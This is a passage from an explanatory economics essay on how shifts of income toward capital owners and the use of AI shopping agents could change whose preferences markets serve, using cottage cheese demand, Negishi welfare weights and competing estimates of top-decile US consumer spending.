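# Whose preferences markets follow when AI agents and owners of capital do more of the buying

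## What does it mean for a market to follow people's preferences?

In a market economy, firms decide for themselves how much cheese, housing or medicine to produce, mostly by looking at what sells and at what price. The things people buy this year therefore shape what factories make next year. But a firm responds to a want only if it expects somebody to pay for satisfying it, so the common summary that markets give people what they want is incomplete. Artificial intelligence (AI) could alter this link between wants and production. It may change who has money to spend, it can choose for people who would rather not shop, and the companies that build it buy land, chips and electricity that others want too. Cottage cheese is a good example of how the link ordinarily works.

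### How a change in taste reaches the factory

Americans' consumption of cottage cheese fell from 4.5 pounds per person in 1975 to 1.91 pounds in 2022. Then, in 2023, high-protein recipes began to spread on TikTok. The volume sold in US shops rose from 534.6 million pints in 2022 to 746.6 million in 2025, according to Dairy Herd Management's *The Unexpected Return of Cottage Cheese*. DairyReporter's *Americans eating more cottage cheese, cheese and yogurt as dairy demand strengthens* (2026) puts consumption in 2025 at 2.6 pounds per person. Since buyers' opinion of the cheese changed while the cheese itself hardly did, it is fairly clear that their preferences drove the increase. ConsumerAffairs likewise attributes empty shelves in US supermarkets to a surge in demand, rather than a milk shortage or a breakdown in transport.

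When people want more of a product than the existing plants can make, shops run out or charge more. Both happened in Canada. The food researcher Sylvain Charlebois, cited in CTV News' *Cottage cheese craze causes challenges for market* (2026), estimates that cottage cheese prices there have risen roughly 60% since 2020, to about five dollars a tub, though some of that is the general rise in food prices. The American increase looks milder. Berk (2026), in *Cottage cheese sales top $2 Billion*, reports that in the year to February 2026 shoppers spent 19% more on cottage cheese and bought 14% more units, which works out at about 4% more per unit. Even this may overstate how much the prices of individual products rose, because sales of the big brands grew much faster than sales of cheaper store-brand tubs.

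A small rise can still matter to producers if the prices of their other products don't change, and US dairy prices overall rose only 0.5% between September 2023 and September 2026. Economists call this a price signal. The manager of a cheese plant can notice that milk earns more as cottage cheese than as cheddar without knowing anything about TikTok.

Higher earnings then attract investment. The Canadian cheesemaker Saputo is putting 600 million Canadian dollars into cottage cheese, cream cheese and high-protein drinks, and expects the projects to add about 140 million to its profits (Zimmerman, 2026, *Saputo invests $600M to expand high-protein dairy*). Gay Lea, a Canadian cooperative, is spending more than 200 million Canadian dollars on cottage cheese capacity (Bhowmik, 2026, *Gay Lea Foods ploughs investment into cottage cheese expansion*). In Blair, Wisconsin, Associated Milk Producers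 Inc. (AMPI), a cooperative owned by dairy farmers, is converting a cheddar plant to make cottage cheese. Its marketing chief told Wisconsin Public Radio that national capacity had fallen behind demand and that the switch would turn the farmers' milk into a more valuable product (*Demand for Cottage Cheese Rises, Wisconsin Coop Responds*, 2026). The conversion also hurts workers who had no part in the fashion. In its notice to state officials, AMPI (2026) announced a temporary layoff of 86 employees from the end of March 2026, with regular work to resume in early 2027.

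About four years separate the first viral recipes from the first tub of cottage cheese produced in Blair. Part of the delay is construction time, and part is uncertainty about whether demand will last long enough for a new plant to pay off. Michael von Massow, a food economist at the University of Guelph, told CTV News that producers have to ask whether cottage cheese will be cool until September or for several years. Strictly speaking, then, firms follow their own forecasts of what people will spend.

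In the meantime, the price also determines who goes without. There is a similar shortage of whey protein, a by-product of cheesemaking used in protein powders. Glanbia, an Irish nutrition company, will not have its extra capacity ready until 2027. An analyst told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that high prices could lead some consumers to give up the powders before then, which might ease the shortage.

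### Consumer sovereignty

Economists use the term *consumer sovereignty* for an economy in which buyers' choices direct production. Historians usually credit the term to the English economist William Harold Hutt, who set it out in *Economists and the Public* (1936). Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, traces the idea back further, to the American economist Frank Fetter, who in 1905 called the market a democracy "where every penny gives a right of vote", and to Ludwig von Mises, who used the same comparison in the 1920s against socialists who believed that capitalism put the rich in command.

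Hutt's definition of consumer sovereignty is more political than the phrase suggests. He considered consumers sovereign as long as they had not handed over to the state, for authoritarian use, their "power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)". He contrasted the sovereign consumer with a planning board, or with a cartel or trade union strong enough to hold back production. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Hutt cared mainly about who holds power in a free society and only in passing about efficiency. Contemporaries found the idea hard to follow, and the reviewer for *The Economic Journal* admitted to not understanding what the term meant.

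Hutt also meant it as an ideal for judging economies, and did not suppose that any existing economy met it. In a passage that the blogger DBx (2019) reproduces, Hutt writes that economists can judge production only by how far it is "a response to consumers' will". The encyclopedia article *Consumer Sovereignty* explains that later writers have used the term both as a description (buyers' choices do steer the economy) and as a norm (they should). The two are easy to confuse. The cottage cheese boom is decent evidence for the description, at least for a cheap food that people buy often and can judge for themselves. It has no bearing on whether buyers' choices *should* steer the economy. Hutt thought they should because of the value of liberty.

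### Wanting, being willing to pay, and paying

The comparison with voting obscures the difference between wanting something and paying for it. A *preference* is what a person would rather have. *Willingness to pay* is the most a buyer would pay for something, and it depends on the buyer's income as well as how much they want it. *Spending* is the money that changes hands.

Suppose a student loves cottage cheese but can afford at most three dollars a tub, while a lawyer who cares little about it would pay up to eight. At two dollars both buy, and the shop records two identical sales. At five dollars the student stops buying. The student's preference is unchanged and still the stronger of the two, but the sales data now show only the lawyer's purchase. A producer cannot tell from those data whether a person dislikes the product or cannot afford it. Something like this seems to be happening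 in Canada, where the dietitian Chelsea Cross used to recommend cottage cheese to clients as a cheap alternative to Greek yogurt and now finds that the two cost about the same.

Hutt believed that each person's preferences ought to have equal influence on production, but conceded that richer people can back theirs with more money.

Even where incomes are equal, markets fail to reflect some preferences. One reason is that production can harm third parties. People who live downstream of a dairy farm may find manure in their water, but their objection does not affect the price of its milk unless a law or a tax makes the farm pay for the pollution. Markets also supply too little of public goods such as clean air and early warning of epidemics, because everyone benefits from them whether or not they have paid, so private firms have trouble charging for them.

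Satisfying a want is less of an achievement if other people can produce that want. Influencers did much to create the taste for cottage cheese. The head of Wisconsin's cheesemakers' association also credits new federal dietary guidelines that recommend more protein, and weight-loss drugs, whose users eat less and look for concentrated protein. Fellner and Spash (2014), in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought*, consider the sovereign consumer an illusion. Hutt accepted that other people shape our tastes, sometimes on purpose, and doubted that persuasive advertising did society much good, but he thought economists had no business ranking one taste above another. Frederic Benham, a colleague from the London School of Economics, argued that a monarch whom slaves advise and cajole is still a monarch. That seems right for a shopper who can ignore the advertisement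 and walk past the shelf, but it assumes that the shopper still makes the decision.

### What a purchase is for, and where the money comes from

When someone buys a tub of cottage cheese to eat, the purchase is part of *final demand*, which is spending on things that people use for their own sake. (National statisticians also count firms' investment as final demand.) The dairy's spending on milk, electricity and steel tanks is *derived demand*, because the dairy buys them only to make products it expects to sell. Consumers' preferences can also affect suppliers further up the chain. Dairy farmers often receive a bonus for milk with more protein, so a fashion for high-protein food may change how they feed their cows.

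Confusing the two kinds of demand leads to double counting. The US Department of Agriculture's *Dairy Products 2025 Summary* (2026) records 471 million pounds of creamed and 422 million pounds of lowfat cottage cheese in 2025, each up by more than 11% on the year before. It also lists 514 million pounds of curd, most of which, a footnote explains, goes into the other two products. Dairy Herd Management's *AMPI to Convert Wisconsin Cheddar Plant into Massive Cottage Cheese Facility* gives a total of nearly 1.2 billion pounds for the first ten months of that year, which one can reach only by adding the curd to the cheese made from it. Finished cheese for those months came to about 750 million pounds.

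Derived demand normally follows consumer demand closely. A dairy that buys milk this week will soon stop buying it if people don't buy the tubs. Investment takes longer to adjust. Saputo's new equipment will arrive in stages through 2027 and 2028, and if the fashion ends before then, the company will have spent a great deal of money to meet a preference that no longer exists.

Workers at the Blair plant receive *labor income*, which is pay for work, while Saputo's shareholders receive *capital income*, which comes from owning things and includes profits, interest, rent and capital gains. Many people have some of each, for instance a cheesemaker with a pension fund. The *labor share* is the part of a country's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. It helps determine whose wants firms will find worth serving, because the people who earn wages or profits from making this year's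 goods can spend that money on next year's.

### Letting someone else choose

People often make choices in a market on behalf of someone else. A parent shops for a child, a purchasing manager buys for a hospital, and the managers of a cooperative decide what to do with its farmers' milk. Economists call the one who acts the *agent* and the person or organization the agent is supposed to act for the *principal*. The arrangement can go wrong because the agent has interests of its own, such as a commission from the seller. Even a loyal agent can misjudge what the principal would like.

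The same money can buy less satisfaction when somebody else chooses what to buy. Waldfogel (2004) found that people's own purchases gave them between 10% and 18% more value per dollar than the gifts they received. Most people who give presents mean well, so this gap gives some idea of how much misjudgment alone can reduce the value of a purchase. The figure should not be applied to an *AI shopping agent*, a system that searches, compares and may pay for goods on a user's behalf. A gift giver usually works without instructions, whereas an agent has the user's request and perhaps a record of past purchases. It might therefore choose better than a gift giver and, on a tedious errand, better than the user.

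### Three changes that are easy to confuse

These terms let us distinguish three things that people tend to treat as one when they worry about AI and markets.

Money may move to different people. Suppose a dairy replaces most of its packers with machines. The packers' wages shrink and the owners' profits grow, but everyone still chooses their own purchases. Markets would then follow the owners' preferences more and the packers' less, because the owners would have more money to spend and the packers would have less.

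People may keep their income but let AI agents choose what they buy. For example, a packer who keeps their job and wage might tell a shopping agent to stock the fridge with something high in protein. Markets would then follow the agent's selections, which might not match what the packer would have picked.

Spending may also serve production instead of anyone's consumption. When a company buys chips and electricity to build AI, no household is consuming anything yet, and if the resulting system is mainly used to build the next one, the eventual consumer can be many steps away. Markets would then follow what firms expect to be profitable, and households' preferences would count only as far as they affect those expectations. Whether markets keep the economy serving people depends a good deal on how strong that effect remains.

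These changes are easy to confuse because they involve the same companies and people. A shareholder who spends a dividend on a yacht adds to final demand. If the company instead keeps the profit and buys chips with it, that demand is derived, even though the shareholder ultimately owns the chips. When a shopping agent orders cottage cheese, the purchase is still the user's consumption, paid for out of the user's income. When a firm has software buy its electricity, software also makes the choice, but no consumer is involved. Evidence about one change is therefore poor evidence about the others. A jump in orders placed by agents would not show that wealth had moved, and record spending on data centers would not show that consumers had started leaving their choices to software.

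## How much does each buyer's preference count?

Economists can use theory to calculate how much influence over production shifts when income moves from workers to owners, at least in an idealized economy. Suppose such an economy has 90 workers who share an income of 60, about 0.67 each, and 10 owners who share 40, or 4 each. Workers spend 80% of their income on a basic good and 20% on a premium good, and owners do the reverse.

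Sellers of the basic good then take in 56, with 48 from workers and 8 from owners. If all hundred people had the same income and their tastes were unchanged, sellers would take in 74. So even before any income shifts, less of the basic good is produced than if each person's preferences counted equally.

### Negishi's theorem

In 1960 the Japanese economist Takashi Negishi, in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utility. *Utility* is a number for how well off a person is. A *competitive equilibrium* is a set of prices at which people buy what they like best within their budgets, firms make as much profit as they can, and nothing runs short. With n people, the sum is

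a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

where U₁ is the first person's utility and a₁ is that person's *welfare weight*. Each weight is the inverse of the person's *marginal utility of income*, which is the extra utility they would get from one more dollar. An extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has many, so richer people have larger weights.

The American economist Brad DeLong (2003), in *The Market's Social Welfare Function*, gives a short derivation. Take a tiny amount of the basic good from a worker and hand it to an owner. If the weighted sum is already at its maximum, this cannot raise it, and neither can the opposite move. The weighted loss and the weighted gain must therefore be equal:

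worker's weight × worker's marginal utility of the good = owner's weight × owner's marginal utility of the good

Now consider how the two people shop. Anyone who has spent their money well gets the same utility from the last dollar spent on each good, since otherwise they would buy more of one and less of the other. The marginal utility of a good is therefore its price times the marginal utility of income. Worker and owner pay the same price, which cancels:

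worker's weight × worker's marginal utility of income = owner's weight × owner's marginal utility of income

The weights must then be in inverse proportion to the marginal utilities of income.

Calculating the weights requires an assumption about how fast marginal utility falls. In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2016), DeLong takes utility to be the logarithm of lifetime wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. The marginal utility of wealth is then 1 divided by wealth, and a buyer's weight equals their wealth. In an economy that lasts one period, income takes the place of wealth. A worker's weight is 0.67 and an owner's is 4, a ratio of 1 to 6. Tastes don't affect the weights. In *The Economy's Potential*, Goeree (2024) works through a case in which two people like opposite goods, and their weights are still proportional to their incomes.

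A dollar counts the same whether a worker or an owner spends it. One more dollar raises a worker's utility at a rate of 1.5 and an owner's at a rate of 0.25, and multiplying each rate by that buyer's weight gives 1. The owner's weight is six times the worker's because a dollar does six times as much for a worker. Counting dollars equally therefore amounts to treating an owner's well-being as six times as important.

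The ratio depends on what we assume about marginal utility. In DeLong's *A Non-Sokratic Dialogue on Social Welfare Functions* (Equitable Growth, 2003), an economics professor supposes that marginal utility falls with the square of wealth. The ratio in the example would then be 1 to 36, and Bill Gates would have about 400 million times the weight of the professor's colleague. If an extra dollar is instead worth the same to everybody, all the weights are equal, as *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) explains, and the market outcome maximizes the unweighted sum of utilities. Few people would accept that assumption for a packer and a billionaire. The ratio of 1 to 6 is therefore an illustration, and the theory more firmly supports the claim that the weights rise with income.

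These weights follow from people's budgets, and nobody in the economy chooses them. The method described in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) shows this. Economists start with a guess, work out who would overspend, adjust the weights and repeat. With equal weights in the example, everyone would get goods worth 1, and the workers together would consume 90 on an income of 60. The overspending stops only when the workers' weights fall to 0.67 and the owners' rise to 4.

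### One dollar, one vote

An old objection to all of this is that nobody can compare one person's utility with another's. The British economist Lionel Robbins made it in 1932, and most economists came to agree. It matters here because the weights depend on the units used to measure utility. If we multiplied the numbers for an owner's utility by six, the owner's marginal utility would be six times as high and the owner's weight would drop to that of a worker, even though nothing in the economy had changed. A ratio of 1 to 6 has meaning only if the two utilities are on a common scale.

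*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) suggests a common scale, using an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. People cannot perceive very small changes, such as a second grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. The smallest change that a person reliably notices can serve as a unit of utility, and the difference between two situations can be measured by counting these units. A starving person notices the first dollar's worth of bread, whereas someone who consumes $500 worth of goods a day is unlikely to notice one dollar more. In psychology, Weber's law holds that the smallest noticeable change is roughly proportional to the starting amount. If people perceive goods in that way, their utility is logarithmic, so the assumption of logarithmic utility has some support from outside economics.

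On this scale, Argenziano and Gilboa distinguish two principles. "One person, one vote" gives every person's noticeable steps the same weight. "One dollar, one vote" weights people by their wealth, as a competitive equilibrium does under their assumptions. Frank Fetter's 1905 comparison of pennies with votes was therefore close to a theorem. The ethical half of the proposal seems weaker to me than the perceptual half would lead one to expect.

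It is well established that people notice proportional changes, but it does not follow that every noticeable step brings the same benefit, whoever takes it. If it did, someone with an unusually fine palate would have a stronger claim to good food than someone who enjoys it just as much but notices fewer differences.

Argenziano and Gilboa criticize markets for leaving inequality in place, but they do not claim that trade creates it. In an economy whose only good is money, there is nothing to trade, so everyone keeps what they started with. That allocation still maximizes a sum in which the rich have the larger weights.

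### When income moves to the owners

If the workers' total income falls to 30 and the owners' rises to 70, each worker has 0.33 and each owner has 7, so an owner's weight rises from 6 times a worker's to 21 times. Spending on the basic good falls to 38, of which 24 comes from workers and 14 from owners.

| | Incomes 60 and 40 | Incomes 30 and 70 | Equal incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per worker | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
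| Income per owner | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Owner's weight relative to a worker's | 6 | 21 | 1 |
| Spending on the basic good | 56 | 38 | 74 |

Nobody's tastes have changed, although a firm that looked only at its sales might think they had. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) shows that if incomes are fixed and each person would divide their budget the same way at any income, total demand matches that of a single consumer whose tastes are an average of everybody's, weighted by income. In the example, this imaginary consumer spends 56% of the budget on the basic good before the shift and 38% after it.

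### Why the harm depends on supply

The workers are worse off with half the income. Whether the owners' spending also hurts them depends on how the goods are made.

Suppose firms can make any amount of the basic good at a cost of 1 per unit. Competition keeps the price at 1 before and after the shift, so workers buy 24 units instead of 48 only because their income has halved. A worker who kept an income of 0.67 while the others lost half of theirs could still buy as much as before, so the owners' preference for the premium good would not harm this worker.

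That changes if a firm has to pay for design, equipment or advertising before it sells anything. Suppose one firm makes the basic good, has a fixed cost of 8, and keeps 20% of its sales after paying for materials and labor. On sales of 56, its gross profit is 11.2, which covers the fixed cost. If sales are only 38, gross profit is 7.6, which is less than the fixed cost, so the firm drops the product. The lucky worker now loses too, because no one can buy the good, whatever their income. This is a simple version of the *market-size effect*, the tendency of firms to develop more products, and compete harder, where buyers spend more.

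In this case a worker's influence depends on how many others want the same thing. The firm needs sales of 40, which it gets as long as workers have at least a third of all income. Above that line a fall in their income costs them some units of the good, and just below it they lose the good altogether. (Taken literally, logarithmic utility would make that loss infinite, so it is better to imagine that they fall back on an inferior substitute.)

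In this example, though, the product disappears only if something prevents the firm from raising its price, such as a cheap rival that would take its customers. If buyers kept spending 38 in total, a price rise of about 1.3% would be enough to save the product. A larger shift in income would require a larger rise, around 16% if workers had only 10 of the 100.

Land is different again, because nobody can make more of it. Suppose incomes are back at their original levels, there are 100 units of land, and everyone spends 30% of their income on renting land and the other 70% on things that firms can produce at constant cost. Total rent is 30, so each unit costs 0.30, and the workers, who pay 18 in rent, get 60 units.

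Now suppose the owners' income rises from 40 to 140 while the workers still earn 60. The price of a unit of land doubles, which takes total rent to 60. The workers still pay 18 but get 30 units, half of what they had. Because rent is 30% of their budget, the doubling hurts them about as much as a 19% pay cut would. The ratio of weights is 1 to 21, the same as when the workers' income fell. How much land a worker gets depends on their income relative to everyone else's, whereas their own income decides how much they get of goods that firms can make more of.

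The result assumes that workers rent. A worker who owned a plot would gain from its rising price. The new demand need not come from consumers, since a company that wanted the land for a data center would push up the rent in the same way.

### What the theorem leaves out

Negishi's proof relies on conditions that real economies only partly meet. DeLong lists the main ones: no harm to third parties, no increasing returns, good information about products, and no firm with power over prices. Markets must also be complete, so that people can, for instance, insure against losing their jobs to a machine. The fixed-cost case violates the condition on returns, because the firm's average cost falls as it sells more. A market may then drop a product that is worth more to its buyers than it costs to make, and the weights no longer describe the outcome properly.

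Even where the conditions hold, total demand can be hard to predict. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that the demands of ordinary consumers can add up to almost any pattern. Toda and Walsh (2024) explain in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* that this happens because prices affect incomes. If you own a lot of something and its price goes up, you are richer and may want more of it. They describe an economy of two people with equal possessions and mirror-image tastes that can settle at any of three sets of prices. Incomes differ from one set to the next, and so does the weight of each person's preferences.

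The worked example fixes incomes in advance. In a real economy, shifting spending from the basic good to the premium good would change the wages of the people who make them, which would change spending again. The first calculation of each buyer's weight would therefore be only a starting point.

Total demand is also a poor guide to whether people are better off. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev imagine an economy with an income of 3, where people spend 1 on one good and 2 on another. A tariff raises the price of the first good from 1 to 32 and lowers the price of the second from 64 to 32. If everybody has the same tastes, the change is as bad as losing half their income. But the sales figures would be the same if the economy consisted of two people who each wanted only one of the goods. The person who wanted the second good would then gain the equivalent of 2, while the other would lose a little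 less than 1.

A more common mistake is to treat the weights as a justification for the distribution. The textbook chapter *Welfare* calls them "just an analytical tool" and warns that their existence does not make a distribution of consumption desirable or just. Any efficient outcome, however unequal, maximizes the weighted sum of people's utilities for some set of weights.

Several well-known models in climate economics use Negishi's weights to calculate the best carbon price. In a model that adds up the utility of all regions without these weights, the best policy includes moving huge sums from rich countries to poor ones. Modelers considered that unrealistic and added the weights to remove the gain from such transfers. Stanton objects that the weights in effect make well-being count for more in richer regions, and that most people who use the results don't know this. She also finds the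 method inconsistent, because modelers assume that a dollar means less to richer people when comparing the present with a wealthier future, but cancel out that assumption when comparing Europe with Africa.

The choice of weights changes the recommended climate policy. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) runs one of these models, William Nordhaus's RICE, with Negishi's weights and with equal weights, allowing no transfers between regions. With equal weights, the best uniform carbon price for 2025 was about 15% higher, and when the price could differ between regions, total emissions were 21% lower. Africa accounts for much of the difference in the uniform price because it suffers most from warming and has little weight under Negishi's method.

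Lang's simulations also support DeLong in a disagreement with Stanton, at least for anyone who thinks that people should count equally. Stanton wrote that the Negishi-weighted advice would be optimal only in a world where redistribution is impossible. DeLong replied that it would not be optimal even there, because a government that could not redistribute should still count everyone's utility equally when it chooses its other policies.

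Nordhaus has a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. He has described the maximization as a way to calculate what competitive markets would do, and has said that it has no ethical force if the distribution of wealth is unacceptable. But a government cannot conclude what it should do from that calculation without some further argument.

### Can transfers fix the weights?

Many economists would accept all of the above and still deny that anything is wrong with markets. *The other DeLong quibble* (2010), a post by an economics teacher on the blog Offsetting Behaviour, sharply distinguishes market failures from outcomes that people dislike, and counts poverty among the latter. On this view, markets should be used for efficiency, and governments that want a different distribution should transfer money.

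The *second welfare theorem* supports this. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Under suitable conditions, any Pareto efficient outcome can arise as a competitive equilibrium if a government first redistributes wealth appropriately. This means that for any choice of weights in Negishi's sum, there are incomes that produce them.

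In the worked example, after the workers' income has fallen to 30, a transfer of 3 from each owner brings spending on the basic good back to 56. A transfer of 6 from each owner makes all incomes equal and brings that spending to 74. No official has to know what workers like or tell a firm what to make. The transfer would also bring back the product with the fixed cost, if a firm was willing to start making it again.

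It also works for land. When the owners' income rises to 140, the workers need about 14 of the extra 100 to be as well off as before. They would still have less land, but more of everything else, and the owners would keep most of their gain. So the growth could benefit everyone, but whether it does depends on somebody making the transfer. Stanton quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who calls arguments that appeal to compensation that could be paid "either redundant or unconvincing". The argument is redundant if the workers receive the 14, because we can see directly that they have not lost, and unconvincing if they don't, because the possibility of a transfer doesn't make up for their loss.

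The transfers are harder to make than the theorem suggests, because it assumes they are *lump-sum*, meaning that their size does not depend on anything the person does. Actual governments tax wages, profits or spending, and people respond by working, saving or buying less. *Welfare* shows that such taxes generally prevent some worthwhile trades, so redistributing this way reduces efficiency. The economist Leslie Shiell, whom Lang quotes, writes that unrestricted lump-sum transfers "scarcely exist outside the confines of economic theory". This is a reason to expect less redistribution than the theorem allows, but it does not imply that there will be none.

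A second difficulty is that efficiency may depend on who has the money. Lang makes this point about carbon emissions, and it also applies to the families who live downstream of a dairy farm. How much they would pay for clean water depends on their income, so the efficient amount of manure in the river changes when their income does. A government therefore cannot set that amount before deciding how income should be distributed.

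Finally, someone has to want to make the transfers. In a reply to DeLong on Econlib (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan doubts that politics gives the poor more weight than markets do. He cites figures in which the poorest tenth receive about 2.3% of national income whether their country's economy is relatively free or not. This is only a correlation, and we can infer little from a constant share about how well the poor live, but it counts against the idea that freer markets shrink their share.

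Caplan's more interesting argument is about the Bengali peasant in DeLong's dialogue, whose preferences count one sixteen-trillionth as much as Bill Gates's. Caplan argues that if immigration law allowed the peasant to take a low-skilled job in the United States, those preferences would count for enormously more without any transfer. He is right that people can make their preferences count for more by earning money as well as by receiving it from others, but they can earn it only as long as somebody wants to hire them.

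## Do rich households and AI agents already dominate purchasing?

Estimates of the share of US consumer spending done by the highest-income tenth of households range from 23% to 46%, so it is unclear how close the United States comes to the worked example, in which a tenth of the population did 40% of all spending. Even at 46%, that tenth spends less than everyone else combined, though the highest-income fifth may well account for more than half. AI agents are nowhere near dominating purchasing. Over the Black Friday weekend of 2026, they placed about 0.05% of orders by value at Stripe, a large payment company.

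### Working out spending from saving

News reports often claim that the top tenth of households by income do nearly half of all consumer spending. The figure is an estimate by Moody's Analytics, a research firm that does not observe anyone's purchases. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, explains that Moody's infers spending from saving. (In a "K-shaped" economy, the spending of richer households pulls away from everyone else's.) The Federal Reserve surveys households every three years about what they earn and own, and publishes quarterly totals for the money that flows into and out of financial assets. Moody's combines the two to estimate how much each income group saves, then subtracts that from the group's disposable income to estimate its spending.

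If the top tenth of households have a disposable income of 40 and save 5, they spent 35. An error in either figure makes the spending estimate wrong by the same amount, so if they actually saved 10, they spent only 30.

Moody's has already corrected one such error, its failure to allow properly for the higher tax rates that richer people pay. Its estimate of the top tenth's share of spending was 49.2% in mid-2025 before the correction and 45.8% for 2025 as a whole after it, according to a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished.

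Critics think this is still too high. The column cites Antoine Levy, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, who says that most estimates put the top tenth's share of income after taxes and benefits at between 30% and 37%. Since richer people tend to save more of their income, their share of spending ought to be lower still. Beacon Economics, a consulting firm, applies the same argument to the top fifth, who receive roughly half of after-tax income but do nearly 60% of the spending, Moody's estimates. If households as a whole saved 5% of their income, and the top fifth had exactly half of the income and did 60% of the spending, the top fifth would be spending 14% more than they earned while everybody else saved 24%, which is hard to believe.

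According to Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, rising share prices lead rich people to spend more of their income, and also to spend cash from selling shares at a profit (Pringle 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*). The top fifth own almost 90% of corporate shares and mutual funds. The national accounts do not count gains on shares as income, so a household can spend more than its measured income for years without getting into trouble. But when one rich household sells shares to another, the two together have no more cash than before. For the whole group to spend more than its income, money has to come from outside it, for instance from companies that buy back their own shares. Share gains could explain some of the gap between rich households' spending and their measured income, though probably not all of it.

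### Asking people what they bought

The more obvious method is to ask households what they spend. For its Consumer Expenditure Surveys, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics interviews roughly 20,000 households about large or regular expenses and has another 11,000 or so keep diaries of everyday purchases. In 2024, the top tenth accounted for 23% of reported spending.

This estimate is almost certainly too low. The surveys cover only what households pay for themselves, which leaves out the health insurance that employers buy for their staff. Partly for that reason, the surveys now capture less than 60% of the consumption in the national accounts. Respondents also forget expenses, especially gambling losses, media subscriptions and alcohol, and according to the Bloomberg column, people with the highest incomes are the most reluctant to discuss their finances.

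*Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis by Hoham and Yang, gives some idea of how badly expenditure surveys cover the rich. The top fifth receive about 47% of all income in those surveys, but 60% in the Federal Reserve's survey, which makes an effort to include wealthy households. If the expenditure surveys understate the top fifth's share of spending by the same proportion, the true figure would be about 49% instead of 38%. The correction is crude, but the result is roughly halfway between the surveys' figure and Moody's.

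Government statisticians have tried to correct the surveys more carefully. *A Distributional Approach to U.S. Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2024) describes their prototype, which starts from the survey answers and adds estimates of missing items such as employer-paid health insurance. It then adjusts the spending of the top 5%, because the surveys miss some rich people and others underreport, and scales up each spending category to match the national total. This method puts the top tenth's share of spending in 2023 at 25.7%, only slightly higher than in the raw surveys. Between 2017 and 2021, the top 1% of households spent about as much as the bottom 20%.

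The adjustment for the richest households is the weak point. The statisticians had no comprehensive records of what rich people consume, so they borrowed a statistical curve from research on incomes and chose its shape partly by judgment. When they scaled up the figures, they assumed that missing spending was divided among households in the same proportions as reported spending. If the rich did most of the missing spending, the prototype will also understate their share.

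| Estimate | Method | Top tenth | Top fifth | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Income minus estimated saving | 45.8% (2025) | 60% (2026) | Top fifth: 50% before the internet bubble |
| Hoham and Yang | Moody's method, corrected for taxes | none | 57% (2020 to mid-2025) | Top fifth: 53% in the 1990s |
| Consumer Expenditure Surveys | Purchases that households report | 23% (2024) | 38% (2020s) | Top tenth: 23.5% in 2014 |
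| Government prototype | Surveys scaled to national totals | 25.7% (2023) | 39% to 42% (2017 to 2021) | Top tenth: 26.3% in 2000 |

(The prototype's figures for the top fifth rank households by how much they spend, adjusted for family size, while the other estimates rank them by income.)

How much a seller gains from pleasing a rich customer depends partly on which estimate is more accurate. The average household in the top tenth spends about 2.7 times as much as the average household in the other nine tenths by the surveys' figure, and 7.6 times as much by Moody's.

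### Has the share grown?

The rich's share of spending could be rising even if estimates of its size are wrong. Zandi told Bloomberg that he "wouldn't die on the hill" of the 45% figure, but would strongly defend the claim that the top tenth's and top fifth's shares have risen significantly over the past 30 to 35 years. In Moody's data, the top fifth's share has risen from 50% in the run-up to the internet bubble to 60% now.

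Hoham and Yang give reason to doubt that the increase was so large. They use nearly the same method and find that the top fifth's share of consumer spending rose from an average of 53% in the 1990s to 57% in the 2020s. By their estimates, rich households accounted for more than half of consumer spending well before the current AI boom. They also find that the top fifth's share of earnings rose by six percentage points and its share of wealth by ten. Spending probably rose least because people who become richer tend to save some of the extra money. Hoham and Yang report averages over several years, which is sensible because the underlying quarterly data are volatile.

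The surveys show no increase in rich households' share of spending, and Beacon Economics argues that the top fifth's share peaked around 1999 and has mostly drifted down since. But this evidence is weakened because the surveys have captured less and less of national consumption over the decades. If the missing purchases were disproportionately made by the rich, their share would look stable while it was rising. The prototype, which gives 26.3% in 2000 and 25.7% in 2023, has the same problem because it relies on the same survey answers. The best guess seems to be an increase of a few percentage points over thirty years, though there may have been no increase.

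The evidence that the gap has widened over the past few years is better, though it concerns growth in spending, not its level. *Tracking the K‑Shaped Economy* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics, uses a panel of 200,000 people whose shopping the research firm Numerator tracks. In these data, households earning more than $125,000 a year have driven the growth in retail spending since 2023. Households earning less than $40,000 cut back at first, and their spending after inflation did not return to its January 2023 level until mid-2024. Before that, for most of the period from 2018 to early 2022, spending by lower-income groups grew faster, partly because of pandemic relief and a strong market for low-paid work.

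Horwich looked at the same data a few weeks earlier and called the trend subtle, if there was one at all. The two accounts are compatible. Liberty Street Economics starts in 2023, after the poorer groups had made their gains, and adjusts for inflation, while Horwich starts in 2020 and does not adjust for it. Over that longer period, spending grew by 36% among high-income households and 29% among low-income ones. If a group started with half of all spending, and its spending grew by 36% while everyone else's grew by 29%, its share would rise only to 51.3%. Moody's, by contrast, puts the growth in the top tenth's spending at 62% over roughly the same five years.

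The New York data cover retail purchases other than cars, so they miss many of the services on which the richest households spend heavily, such as expensive restaurants, education and insurance. Households earning more than $250,000 were the only income group whose retail spending did not outpace that of the group below.

None of the methods deals well with people who are rich in assets but not in income. Someone who owns a billion dollars of shares can live on loans against them and report a modest income, and the statistics would then count their spending as that of an ordinary household. Horwich notes that the country's 1,100 or so billionaires hardly appear in spending surveys anyway.

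### Less than half of income goes to workers

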